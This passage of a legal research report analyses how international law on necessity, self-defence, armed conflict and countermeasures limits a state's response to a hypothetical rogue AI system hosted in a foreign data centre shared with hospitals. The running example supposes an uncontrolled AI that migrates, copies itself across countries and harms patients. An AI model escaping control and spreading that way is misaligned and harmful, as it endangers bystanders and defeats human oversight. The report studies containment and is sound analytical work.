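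The plea also helps a government that must act before it knows who launched the system, like the players in the RAND exercise. Germany and the Netherlands both accept that a state may invoke necessity before anyone has established the origin of a cyber operation, according to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a collection of national positions kept by the NATO-accredited centre behind the Tallinn Manual. Germany adds that states should keep trying to establish the origin.

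This flexibility harms states that have done nothing wrong. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the defence in terms of a breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". State B, for example, could lose a data centre for a day through no fault of its own. Lawyers therefore read the conditions narrowly, above all the requirement that the act be the only way.

### Lawful alternatives, even expensive ones

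The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25 excludes the plea if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". Those means include cooperation with other states and international organisations, so State A must also consider what it could do with their help. The plea also does not cover conduct beyond what is strictly necessary.

The cloud provider has offered to suspend the account, which is a lawful means because no state would have to break an obligation. If the suspension would protect State A's hospitals, State A can't plead necessity for cutting power to the building. This holds even if the provider wants compensation for lost business or State A's cyber agency would prefer to do the job itself. Half an hour's delay would change the conclusion only if serious harm would occur in that time.

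The offer also rules out a plea of necessity for a much gentler operation. Suppose State A's agency ignores the provider, breaks into the provider's administration software and stops exactly the same workload, with no noticeable effect on the hospital. If the break-in violated State B's sovereignty, the plea would still fail, because State A could have achieved the same result lawfully by accepting the offer.

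The only-way test therefore differs somewhat from a search for the least harmful effective means. Suppose the provider can't isolate the account but is willing and legally permitted to shut down the whole building, including hospital servers. State A's agency could stop the single workload remotely, but this would breach State B's sovereignty. On the commentary's wording, the availability of the lawful shutdown excludes the plea, even though the shutdown does far more harm to bystanders. A court might resist that result, perhaps by doubting that a shutdown that endangers patients is lawful. But the commentary addresses cost and convenience to the acting state, not cases in which the lawful option does more harm to others.

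State A must also consider what it can do at home. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, lists as lawful alternatives disconnecting the affected parts of a state's own network, repairing vulnerable software and installing backups. If these are enough to repel the threat, the state may not interfere with another state's systems, even if that would be cheaper.

How strict the "only way" requirement is depends on the state's aim. If State A aims to protect three hospitals under attack, they might be able to disconnect from the internet for a day and work on paper. If it aims to prevent the system from spreading, it can't expect every possible victim in every country to disconnect. State A therefore has an incentive to describe its aim broadly, but it must then prove an equally broad danger.

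### What courts have accepted as an alternative

The leading judgment on the plea of necessity is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two series of locks on the Danube, one at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and the other at Nagymaros in Hungary, to produce electricity, improve navigation and protect against floods. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing damage to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. It later argued that a state of necessity had entitled it to do so.

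By fourteen votes to one, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and then abandon the works. The Court accepted that necessity exists in customary law and that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest, but it did not find the dangers certain and imminent enough. It also identified other things Hungary could have done. Hungary could have regularly added gravel to the river to stop the riverbed from sinking below the Nagymaros dam. It could have treated river water to supply Budapest, which the Court acknowledged would cost more. At Gabčíkovo, it could have partly controlled how the water was divided between the canal and the old riverbed.

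It was enough for the judges that Hungary had practical ways of dealing with the danger while keeping the treaty in place. They did not calculate how well the gravel would have worked compared with abandoning the dam. By the same reasoning, a state would struggle to plead necessity if it cut power to a building when the provider had offered to suspend one account. The analogy is limited because Hungary had years to test its alternatives while the dam was still under construction, whereas State A may have an hour.

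The Court spent much less time on alternatives in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building, largely inside the occupied West Bank. Israel argued that it needed the wall to stop deadly attacks on its population. The Court found breaches of humanitarian and human rights law and then considered whether necessity could excuse them. In a sentence that Lahmann quotes, it was not convinced that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests.

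The Court did not propose a specific alternative, but its reference to the route suggests a barrier on Israel's own territory. Judge Buergenthal objected that the Court lacked the facts to reach such sweeping conclusions, and Israel had limited its written statement to whether the Court should answer at all. One sentence in an advisory opinion is weak authority, but it does suggest that a state can't defend the full extent of a measure by proving that it had to do something. State A might convince judges that it had to act against the AI system and still lose because it can't explain why it had to cut off the hospital's half of the building too.

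Two arbitral tribunals reached opposite conclusions about the same economic crisis in Argentina. In the 1990s, Argentina had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising tariffs calculated in US dollars and adjusted for US producer prices. During the crisis it suspended the adjustments, and in January 2002 it converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar while the peso was collapsing. Investors brought claims under the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States.

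CMS, an American company, owned almost 30 per cent of a gas pipeline firm. In its case against Argentina, economists disagreed about whether the country had needed to convert the tariffs. The options before the tribunal included adopting the dollar as the national currency and directly subsidizing the people and industries hurt by the crisis. In its 2005 award, the tribunal asked only whether Argentina had more than one way to respond to the crisis, and refused to decide which policy would have been best. It found that Argentina had several and rejected the plea. Argentina owed CMS about 133 million dollars.

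LG&E, another American company, held shares in three gas distributors and complained about the same measures. In 2006, its tribunal decided that Argentina was not liable for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. The tribunal accepted that there might have been several ways to draft a recovery plan, but it considered an economy-wide package the only means of responding to the crisis and thought any such package had to deal with utility tariffs. It therefore treated the package as the "only way", whereas the CMS tribunal had compared individual policies.

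Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals and had also been on the bench in the Danube case, so different judges can't fully explain the disagreement. It is also only partly about Article 25, because the LG&E tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty and used Article 25 as support. In 2007, a committee reviewing the CMS award criticised that tribunal for treating the clause and the plea as the same test, but left the award of damages in place. CMS is therefore the more direct authority on the customary plea.

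Most tribunals have been closer to CMS. Lahmann reports that the arbitrators in *Sempra*, another case about Argentina, observed that there are always many ways to respond to an economic crisis. If that is right, no government could ever successfully plead necessity in an economic crisis. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also rejected Guinea's claim that it had to extend its customs laws out to sea to protect its tax revenue from fuel sales to fishing boats.

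### When every option breaks the law

Suppose the provider refuses to help, State B does not answer, and defensive steps in State A would not be enough. Working remotely, State A's cyber agency can then either stop the one workload or shut down the whole building. On the French view of sovereignty, both are breaches.

Under the strictest reading, any alternative defeats the plea, so neither operation would be "the only way" because the other one exists. State A would then have a better plea if its agency had never learned how to stop a single workload. The drafters can't have intended that. Under the commentary, an alternative defeats the plea only if it is "otherwise lawful", so a second unlawful option does not count.

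On the looser reading, an alternative defeats the plea only if it involves a lesser breach or none. The remote suspension would then pass the test, and the building shutdown would fail it. Arimatsu and Schmitt reach a similar result by looking at harm. They argue that if several measures would address the danger, the state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states, as long as the chances of success are roughly equal. It is debatable whether the invented figures of 80 per cent for the suspension and 95 per cent for the site cut are roughly equal.

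The lesser breach usually does less harm, but not always. State A's agents could sneak into the building and unplug one cabinet, which would clearly violate State B's territory but hurt hardly anyone. The agency could instead shut down the entire site remotely for six hours, which on the British view might not violate sovereignty. If the aim is to protect innocent states, harm is the more sensible measure. The British view also creates a problem for the looser reading, because if the remote shutdown is lawful, State A could not plead necessity for the nearly harmless break-in, even though the shutdown would affect the hospital.

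The best argument for strictness is that State A judges its own case while State B suffers the harm. The Commission's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German government justified by necessity. If a government only has to show that its choice was reasonable, it can usually find officials who will say it was, and it may keep the technical evidence secret. If any lawful alternative excludes the plea, State A has a strong reason to call the provider and State B's government first.

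A good argument for the looser reading also concerns State B. If State A is determined to stop the system, a rule that rejects the plea for every unlawful option gives it no legal reason to choose the mildest. Allowing the plea only for the least harmful option would encourage State A to spare the hospital.

These arguments are compatible if they apply to different alternatives. An effective lawful alternative should exclude the plea, even if it is inconvenient. Where all the effective measures are unlawful, only the least harmful should qualify. This fits the commentary's wording better than excluding the plea whenever any alternative is conceivable. It also fits the Danube judgment, in which Hungary could have acted within the treaty. But it is still an interpretation. The CMS tribunal did not examine whether each policy it mentioned would have broken some other obligation. A committee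 later criticised a similar omission in the *Enron* case.

### One measure or a whole package

Some critics want to relax the test further. Paddeu and Waibel, whose work Lahmann discusses, argue that a complex crisis needs several measures at once, so no single measure can be the only way. They also object to judging the state in hindsight, because judges who know how a crisis ended can nearly always think of a better measure, but the state had to choose with what it knew at the time. Paparinskis has suggested that practice might gradually shift from "the only way" to "reasonable means". Lahmann sees no sign that states have begun this shift, and he doubts that they should.

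He also thinks the point about complexity matters less for cyber incidents, because these usually have a single source that investigators can identify, at least in principle, and the options for stopping it are limited. His example is malware that is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline. The technicians trace it to one server near Moscow, which they could destroy remotely. Their only choices may be to destroy the server or let the pipe burst.

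One step might not be enough to stop a migrating AI system. Because a second copy is suspected in State C, State A may need to have the account suspended, ask network operators to block some addresses, warn other cloud companies and look for that copy, all at the same time. A tribunal that followed CMS could consider each unlawful step separately and treat the others as alternatives to it. The LG&E approach makes more sense here because the steps only work together.

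But the need for a package shouldn't excuse every measure in it. If the plan would work just as well without the site cut, the cut is not strictly necessary. State A would have to explain what the cut adds, such as stopping an undetected second account in the building. LG&E gives some support for asking this, since the tribunal considered why a recovery plan had to include utility tariffs.

Lahmann accepts that hindsight is a problem in cyber emergencies, where a government may have very little time. A court should ask what State A could reasonably have known when it acted. If engineers discover a week later that an obscure command would have stopped every copy, that should not defeat the plea. The provider's offer is different because State A received it before acting.

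### The hospital in the other state

Article 25 does not excuse a measure that seriously impairs an essential interest of State B, even if that measure is the only effective one State A has. Arimatsu and Schmitt call this the brightest line that a state acting out of necessity may not cross. They think it applies even when the danger to State A is much greater than the harm to State B, and they would resolve doubt against State A.

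The International Law Commission describes the condition more as a balance, in which the acting state's interest must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. But Article 25 still requires that there be no serious impairment, which limits the trade-offs a state can make. State A can't justify knowingly disabling State B's entire emergency service by arguing that this saved ten of its own hospitals.

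In the running example, the suspension raises no such difficulty unless the account belongs to a business that provides something vital. The site cut does, because of the hospital network and the payment processor. The Dutch government counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests, and healthcare surely belongs with them. Whether the impairment is serious depends on facts missing from the example: how many hospitals use the building, whether they have copies of their records elsewhere, and how long they would be cut off. A regional cut that stops ambulances from receiving calls for a day would probably seriously impair a national interest, while one that only stops shops from taking cards for an hour probably would not.

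The states concerned are those to which State A owes the obligation it breaks. If the building also holds State D's tax records, but State A's act breaches no obligation towards State D, the text does not clearly protect State D's interest. CCDCOE's summary is broader, covering the essential interests of any other state. The difference could matter a lot in a shared data centre, whose customers may come from dozens of countries.

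Schaller doubts that this bar is customary law. He finds that governments did not weigh their interests against each other in the incidents that the Commission cites as precedents for the plea. When Portugal seized the property of British subjects to supply its troops in 1832, the argument was about Portugal's safety. When Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas in 1893, it stressed urgency and didn't claim that the seals outweighed other interests. Canada, which seized a Spanish fishing boat in the 1990s, did not think it had committed a breach that needed an excuse. Schaller also relies on Robert Sloane's argument that the balancing idea comes from national criminal law.

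In the Danube judgment, however, the International Court of Justice listed the bar among the relevant conditions and said that these reflected customary law. Schaller replies that the Court cited no practice to support its claim that the plea was customary, that both parties had already agreed to use the Commission's criteria, and that the judges may not have meant to endorse every detail.

His doubt was better founded in 2017 than it is now. Since then, France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have each included some version of the bar in a published position on cyber operations, and Japan has accepted the requirements of Article 25 as a whole. A handful of states is not enough to establish custom, but these states accepted a limit on a plea they might want to use themselves. State A would take a considerable risk if it shut down State B's hospitals on the assumption that the bar does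 not exist.

### Cyber operations

Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* permits a state to act on the plea when this is the "sole means" of safeguarding an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Its wording is more permissive than Article 25's because it begins with what a state may do and omits the bar on impairing other states' interests. Schaller notes that the manual's commentary restores the bar, so the substance is much the same. A third edition, announced in 2021 and planned to take about five years, may change Rule 26.

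The manual's experts disagreed about whether another state's offer of help counts as an alternative. Suppose State D offers help from its computer emergency team, which can lawfully disable the system's access to its stolen credentials. Most of the experts thought that State A would have to accept, because a feasible lawful option exists. A minority would have let State A consider only its own capabilities. The majority's view follows the Commission, which includes cooperation among the available means, and State A could hardly call a break-in the only way while it had an effective offer of help.

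Arimatsu and Schmitt say that State A cannot act unilaterally if State B is willing and able to stop the system, even when State A has better engineers. It is less clear whether State D may help State A with an operation that would be unlawful without the plea. State D can probably join in if necessity makes the operation lawful, but it may be responsible for its own part if necessity merely excuses State A. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no clear state practice on this.

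As of September 2025, CCDCOE's collection contained eight national positions on necessity. The newest was the Czech Republic's, from 2024.

| State | What it says about alternatives | Protection for other states' essential interests |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Does not discuss them | Measures must not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned |
| Netherlands (2019) | There must be "no other real possibility" of acting | Yes, and for the international community |
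| Germany (2021) | Quotes the "only way" condition | Not spelled out |
| Japan (2021) | Adopts the requirements of Article 25 | Adopts the requirements of Article 25 |
| Norway (2021) | Breaking an obligation must be the only way | Refers to obligations of lesser weight or urgency |
| Switzerland (2021) | Breaking an obligation must be the only way | Not spelled out |
| Sweden (2022) | Refers to strict conditions without listing this one | Not spelled out |
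| Czech Republic (2024) | There must be "no other real possibility" of addressing the peril | Yes, and for the international community |

For State A, the most useful addition is the word "real" in the Dutch and Czech positions. It suggests that an alternative has to be available in practice, so a provider that doesn't answer the telephone or a legal procedure that takes three weeks would not defeat the plea. The provider's offer in the running example meets this test. None of the positions covers a choice between two unlawful options of different severity, or specifies how well an alternative has to work.

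Norway's position comes closest to the running example. Norway accepts that a state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. That would support a remote suspension more readily than a site cut. Norway's example assumes that the operation breaches international law, and a system without a state behind it can't breach international law. But the general wording of Norway's position isn't limited in this way.

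These positions describe what a state could do. In 2017 Schaller knew of no case in which a government had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident. The positions are better evidence of what governments think the law allows than of how they would react if another state invoked necessity against them.

### Whether the plea can cover force

The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether necessity can justify force. Some held that only self-defence or a Security Council decision can justify force, and that force by its nature harms an essential interest of the state that suffers it. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no way to respond to a dangerous operation that is not an armed attack and it can't attribute to anyone. They also noted that an operation can count as force without destroying or injuring anything, for example by permanently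 disabling a system.

Schaller sides with the first group. He regards the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Under Article 26 of the Commission's text, the plea cannot excuse a breach of such a norm. Arimatsu and Schmitt reply that only the ban on aggression has that status, because states may lawfully use force in self-defence, by consent or with the Council's authorisation. Their reply answers that objection but does not establish that necessity is another exception to the ban. France accepts the plea in principle but requires that measures taken under it remain peaceful.

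Necessity is unlikely to excuse State A for bombing the substation that supplies the data centre. Britain's bombing of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 is a poor precedent, since the wreck lay in international waters and nobody protested. The Tallinn experts' disagreement matters most for a remote operation that permanently disables the servers. State A would avoid that question by suspending the workload and leaving the equipment intact.

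## Do self-defence, the law of armed conflict and countermeasures require the least harmful effective means?

The plea of necessity probably can't excuse bombing a substation, so a state that wants to use force against a data centre abroad usually has to rely on self-defence. Once it uses force, it must also follow the law of armed conflict. If it wants to act without force and the host state has broken an obligation, it may be able to take countermeasures. All three bodies of law limit what the state may do to the data centre, but they protect different people, and only some of the limits require it to choose the milder measure.

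### Can an AI system carry out an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The US government instead treats any use of force as an armed attack (Roscini 2026, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*).

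It is widely accepted that a cyber operation can qualify as an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of a serious conventional attack, but O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, finds no consensus on how to make the comparison. An AI system that killed dozens of patients by shutting down intensive care units would be a strong candidate, while one that only stole computing time would not. Between these cases is a system that causes a long series of small failures. Many scholars would add the failures together if they came from the same source, but O'Meara does not consider this clearly established in law.

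When a system has copied itself into a hospital's network without doing any damage, it may be hard to tell whether an attack is coming. O'Meara distinguishes preparations that merely make a later attack possible from acts that show one is coming. States may be able to tell which they face from a hostile army's troop movements, but a migrating AI system may offer no such clues. Many scholars accept self-defence against an imminent attack, although state practice is inconclusive. Roscini would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that no time remains for alternatives to force.

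The greatest doubt is about who the attacker can be. Article 51 does not specify this, and lawyers have long argued about whether terrorists or hackers with no state behind them qualify. A majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought they could. O'Meara calls the question unresolved but sees practice and scholarship moving towards that view. His examples are all people or groups of people, namely individual hackers, activist groups, terrorist organisations and companies.

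Allowing self-defence against an AI system that nobody controls would extend the law further. State A can point to the open wording of Article 51 and to the fact that its patients are in the same danger whoever is responsible. But O'Meara treats attributing an attack to a state or private actor as part of the necessity requirement, so a state that can't identify who is responsible may not use force. State A might know exactly which program attacked its hospitals and still have no one to attribute the attack to. It could reply that attribution protects innocent parties from attack, and that it knows which machines to stop. That is a reasonable argument for extending the law, but no state is known to have made it. Until one does, the harm done by a system that nobody directs may be legally closer to a natural disaster than to an armed attack.

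Even if the system's conduct counts as an armed attack, State A would have to use force inside State B, which did not attack anyone. Some states and scholars would allow this if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to end the threat. France rejects the doctrine for cyber operations, and O'Meara finds too little practice to call it established. Less controversially, he argues that force is unnecessary when the host state acts effectively, so State A has no need to use force in State B if State B has the provider suspend the account and this stops the attack.

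### Force as a last resort

Lawyers often trace this requirement to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Green (2006) concludes in *Docking the Caroline* that the formula from that incident is not in itself current customary law but is extremely useful for understanding the subject.

Britain was facing a rebellion in Canada at the time, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned ship, was supplying men and munitions to rebels on Navy Island, in British territory. On 29 December, British-Canadian forces attacked the ship at its dock on the American side, set it on fire and towed it over Niagara Falls, killing a US citizen, as Green recounts. The incident resembles the running example fairly closely because the danger came from private property in a country whose government had not attacked Britain.

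Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a necessity "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required Britain to show that milder steps would not have worked or were not possible. These were warning the people on board or protesting to them, waiting for daylight, trying to separate the innocent from the guilty, and seizing and detaining the ship. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted Webster's principles in 1842 but argued that Britain had met them. Some critics think he accepted them for diplomatic reasons, which would weaken the exchange as a legal precedent.

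State A has an equivalent for every item on that list. It can call the people who control the AI system's hardware, since protesting to the system itself is pointless. It can wait a few hours, if the danger allows, while the hospital moves its records. It can separate the system's account from the hospital's. Suspending the workload while the provider keeps the disks is roughly the closest equivalent in a data centre to detaining a ship. State A would fail Webster's test if it bombed the substation despite an offer to suspend the workload within thirty minutes.

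In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice applied the requirement to commercial infrastructure. On 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988, US warships had destroyed three offshore oil complexes that belonged to the National Iranian Oil Company (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). The United States claimed self-defence after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged one of its warships.

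The Court treated necessity as a strict and objective requirement that left the United States no discretion, and it was not satisfied that attacking the platforms had been necessary. Among other things, it found no evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, although the United States had complained repeatedly about mines and attacks on shipping. The Court took this silence as a sign that the United States had not seen attacking the platforms as necessary. This resembles Webster's requirement of remonstrance, but the Court did not make a prior complaint a condition of self-defence.

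The judgment means that State A's own belief that force is necessary is not enough to justify using it. O'Meara describes a two-stage assessment, in which the victim state decides first and a court, or more often other governments, later judges the decision objectively. The judgment is less helpful on the choice between methods, because the Court did not compare the attacks with less harmful ways of dealing with the platforms. The Court's view of self-defence also did not decide the case. Iran's claim failed because the attacks had not interfered with the commerce protected by a 1955 treaty between the two countries.

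Roscini's examples of alternatives to force include negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defences that do not amount to force. State A does not have to try each of them first if it could reasonably expect them to fail.

O'Meara divides cyber defences into passive and active ones. Passive defences, such as firewalls and software patches, protect State A's own systems. Active defences act against the source of the attack, for example by breaking into the provider's administration software to stop the workload. If either kind can stop the attack without amounting to force, State A may not use force.

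It is less clear how well the alternative must work. In one passage, O'Meara writes that force is unnecessary if passive defences would "reliably and completely" defeat the attack. In another, force becomes necessary only if the alternatives are impractical, unlikely to be effective or without a reasonable chance of success. A suspension with an 80 per cent chance of stopping everything in the building surely meets the reasonable-chance standard, but it is not completely reliable. State A's lawyers would therefore quote the first passage and State B's the second, although the two may be compatible, since the first could describe an easy case without setting a minimum.

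The law on active defences also has a gap. Breaking into the provider's software is milder than bombing, but it may violate State B's sovereignty, and self-defence is traditionally an exception only to the ban on force. Read literally, the law could entitle State A to destroy the building if a break-in would not work, yet give it no right of self-defence to attempt the break-in. Roscini mentions a proposal that self-defence should also justify non-forcible measures. This seems sensible, because a state that may use force to stop an attack should not need a separate justification for stopping it without force.

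### Which force, and against what

Suppose the provider can't be reached, State B refuses to help and only force would stop the attack. State A still has to decide what to hit and how hard. Roscini treats this choice as a matter of proportionality, which he takes to mean whether the method and effects of the response suit its defensive purpose. That test includes whether a smaller operation would have been enough, which falls under necessity as this report defines it.

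Christopher Greenwood, a former judge of the International Court of Justice whom Roscini quotes, argues that a state may not use its more destructive weapons if less destructive ones would achieve the legitimate aims of self-defence. That is very close to requiring the least harmful effective means. He adds that the restriction has less influence as the violence becomes more extensive. David Kretzmer goes further, treating proportionality in self-defence as purely a question of whether the state needed the force for its legitimate ends.

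In *Oil Platforms*, however, the Court compared the amount of damage on each side. After a mine damaged a single US ship, without loss of life, US forces responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The second attack on the platforms was part of this operation. The Court assessed the attack as part of the whole operation, which it found disproportionate.

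Most scholars, including Roscini, would compare the response with what it takes to stop the attack, and treat the damage on each side as evidence of whether the state went too far. The choice of test could matter a great deal to State A if the system has killed two patients so far and will kill many more tomorrow. A limit based on past damage would leave State A little room to respond, but under the majority's test it could do what is required to prevent the next deaths.

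Self-defence also restricts the choice of target. Green and Waters (2015) argue in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions* that the law of self-defence itself limits a state to military targets, separately from the law of armed conflict. O'Meara adds that the target must be connected with the armed attack. When the attacker is not a state, Roscini would confine the response to the attacker and spare the host state's infrastructure, unless the attacker also uses it.

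The accelerators running the system fit this description best. The substation is harder to justify as a target. If State A could attack it because it supplies the system with electricity, any power station that supplies an attacker's computer would also be open to attack. If a target must be military and no army is behind the system, there may be no valid target at all.

Some weapons can't be aimed precisely enough to meet the necessity requirement. O'Meara gives the example of a computer worm that copies itself and may spread beyond the attacker's machines, which would fail the requirement on its face. This is a serious problem for one option Vermeer examined for RAND, using a specialised AI to counter the rogue one. If that AI also had to spread by itself through other people's computers, State A could not easily claim to be hitting only the source of the attack.

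Harm to bystanders counts towards proportionality, wherever they live. O'Meara includes the effects on civilians, other states and the international community, and treats civilian harm as the clearest sign that force is excessive. He warns that if a state can't estimate the harm a cyber operation might do to civilians, it may be unable to meet the proportionality requirement, and the operation would then be unlawful. Destroying one rack of accelerators would therefore be easier to justify than blacking out the district. Neither is lawful self-defence while the provider is still offering a suspension that would stop the attack.

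### Armed conflict and the data centres in the Gulf

The law of armed conflict applies once one state engages in hostilities with another, whichever is in the right. Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in March 2026 are the closest precedent for how that law treats a building like the one in State B. The strikes hit the two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from the strikes damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

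Iran was fighting the United States and Israel at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which Schmitt co-wrote, concludes that Iran also started an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them, including targets that were not US military facilities. By the same logic, State A would trigger the law of armed conflict if it bombed the substation in State B, even if the two governments had been on good terms the day before. A suspension by the provider would not trigger it.

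Fighting an AI system is probably not an armed conflict by itself. The law of armed conflict covers conflicts between states and conflicts with organised armed groups, and a program without people is neither a state nor an armed group. This law becomes relevant if one state attacks another's territory or if the system appears during an existing war.

**Is the building a military objective?** An attacker may target only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian objects.

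According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Iran's defence was that the US military had used the data centres to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Intercept (2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether the facilities had any military use. On 11 March, Iran's quasi-official Tasnim news agency also listed dozens of facilities in the region as suitable targets, including Microsoft and Google data centres. A list organised by company is weak evidence of what a particular building is used for. Just Security stresses that a data centre is a lawful target only if the facility itself is serving the military or is about to, so a contract between Amazon and a military is not enough.

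Iranian state television gave another explanation, that Iran had attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting enemy operations. If so, Iran acted in the wrong order, because an attacker must establish a building's role before attacking it and, in case of doubt, treat it as civilian. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, explains why a building's role is difficult to establish with cloud computing. Providers move work between sites according to demand and conceal the arrangement for security reasons, so an outsider can rarely tell which program is running where. State A would be better informed if the provider had confirmed that the AI system was in the building, but that provider could also suspend the system.

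Just Security doesn't conclude whether the strikes were lawful, because too little is known about how the facilities were used. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) considers that such strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. Besides Iran's strikes, Lawfare mentions reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

The classification may bar State A from attacking at all. If a migrating AI system serves no army, the building that houses it probably makes no contribution to military action and remains a civilian object. State A could object that any operation grave enough to count as an armed attack must also be military action, whoever is behind it, but that argument is untested. If it fails, State A may not bomb the building, however carefully, even in self-defence. Roscini notes that the ban on attacking civilian objects applies even when attacking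 one is necessary to repel the aggressor.

**Does the hospital's part of the building count?** Now suppose State B's army controls the system and uses it against State A. The building is then a military objective that also serves civilians. The United States and Israel take the view that the whole building becomes a target and the attacker does not have to count damage to the hospital's servers inside it, at least if the attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has promoted the view that the attacker must count that damage and try to avoid it.

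The hospital's patients have some protection on both views, because an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect harm. If losing the servers would interrupt critical care and damage people's health, that harm counts even if the servers themselves do not. It is unsettled whether a loss of function without physical consequences counts. There is consensus that inconvenience does not, so an attacker would not have to count people's loss of access to their bank data unless, for example, they went severely hungry as a result. The payment processor in the running example therefore has less protection in wartime than it would under the plea of necessity.

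Copies elsewhere affect both the military advantage of a strike and the harm to civilians. If State B's army can run the system from another site, destroying this one achieves little. The hospital's patients may also lose little if it keeps its records at a second site and that site survives. Cloud companies separate their data centres into groups, called availability zones, so that a failure in one zone does not spread to the others. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the March attacks critically impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region and one in Bahrain.

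### The duty to spare civilians

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the basic duty to take feasible precautions.

People planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances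 do not permit it.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both military and humanitarian considerations. An army does not have to use a less harmful weapon that it lacks or that would not work. But if State A's cyber unit can disable the system as effectively as a missile, State A must use the unit when this would spare civilians. Just Security gives a similar example. On the view that the civilian parts of a building count, an attacker must consider whether a cyber operation could cut off the military's access or disable particular servers. If the attacker could destroy only the area that holds the military servers, it would have to do so.

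Article 57 also covers the choice between targets. When several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must attack the one where this is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose State A could stop the system by destroying either the shared data centre or an isolated military relay station through which State B's army controls the system. If both would give State A a similar advantage, it must choose the relay station. The rule does not apply if the system would keep working without the relay, because the advantages would then differ. Article 57 doesn't specify how similar the advantages have to be.

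Together these rules come close to requiring the effective means least harmful to civilians. But most of them apply only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence, and suspending an account or blocking an address is hardly an act of violence. For such measures, State A would have the more general duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians in its military operations.

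Lawyers have argued fiercely over a "least harmful means" rule in armed conflict. Their dispute is about whether a soldier may kill an enemy fighter who could be captured instead, so it is less relevant to data centres than the rule's name suggests.

In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the International Committee of the Red Cross stated that the force used against people who are not protected from attack must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, argued in 2013 that attackers must sometimes capture or wound an enemy fighter instead of killing him. He limited this duty to fairly narrow circumstances, in which capturing or wounding the fighter would put him out of action without increasing the risk to the attacking force.

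Geoffrey Corn and his co-authors took the opposite position the same year. They argued that soldiers may attack an enemy fighter because he belongs to the enemy's forces, until he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight. In their view, a duty to use the least harmful means against him would import a rule from policing, where officers respond to the threat an individual poses. Soldiers are trying to defeat an opposing force as a whole, and cannot be expected to assess each opponent in that way.

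Neither side disputes the duty to minimise harm to civilians. The people at risk in the running example are hospital patients, so Corn's argument does not give State A a reason to ignore them. His argument would matter if State B's soldiers were operating the system from a control room and State A had to choose between bombing the room and locking the soldiers out remotely. If no civilians were nearby, Goodman's reasoning might favour the remote operation in some circumstances, while Corn and his co-authors would leave the choice to State A.

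### Countermeasures need a breach

State A may take countermeasures only if State B has broken an obligation owed to State A, for example by refusing to act against an AI system it knew about. State A can't take them against the provider or the AI system, because neither is a state.

Articles 49 to 52 of the International Law Commission's 2001 text set the main conditions for countermeasures. Under Article 49, a countermeasure may aim only to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. It therefore doesn't have to involve the data centre. State A could stop performing an aviation treaty and keep State B's airlines out until State B has the account suspended. This might harm nobody in the hospital, but it would probably take too long.

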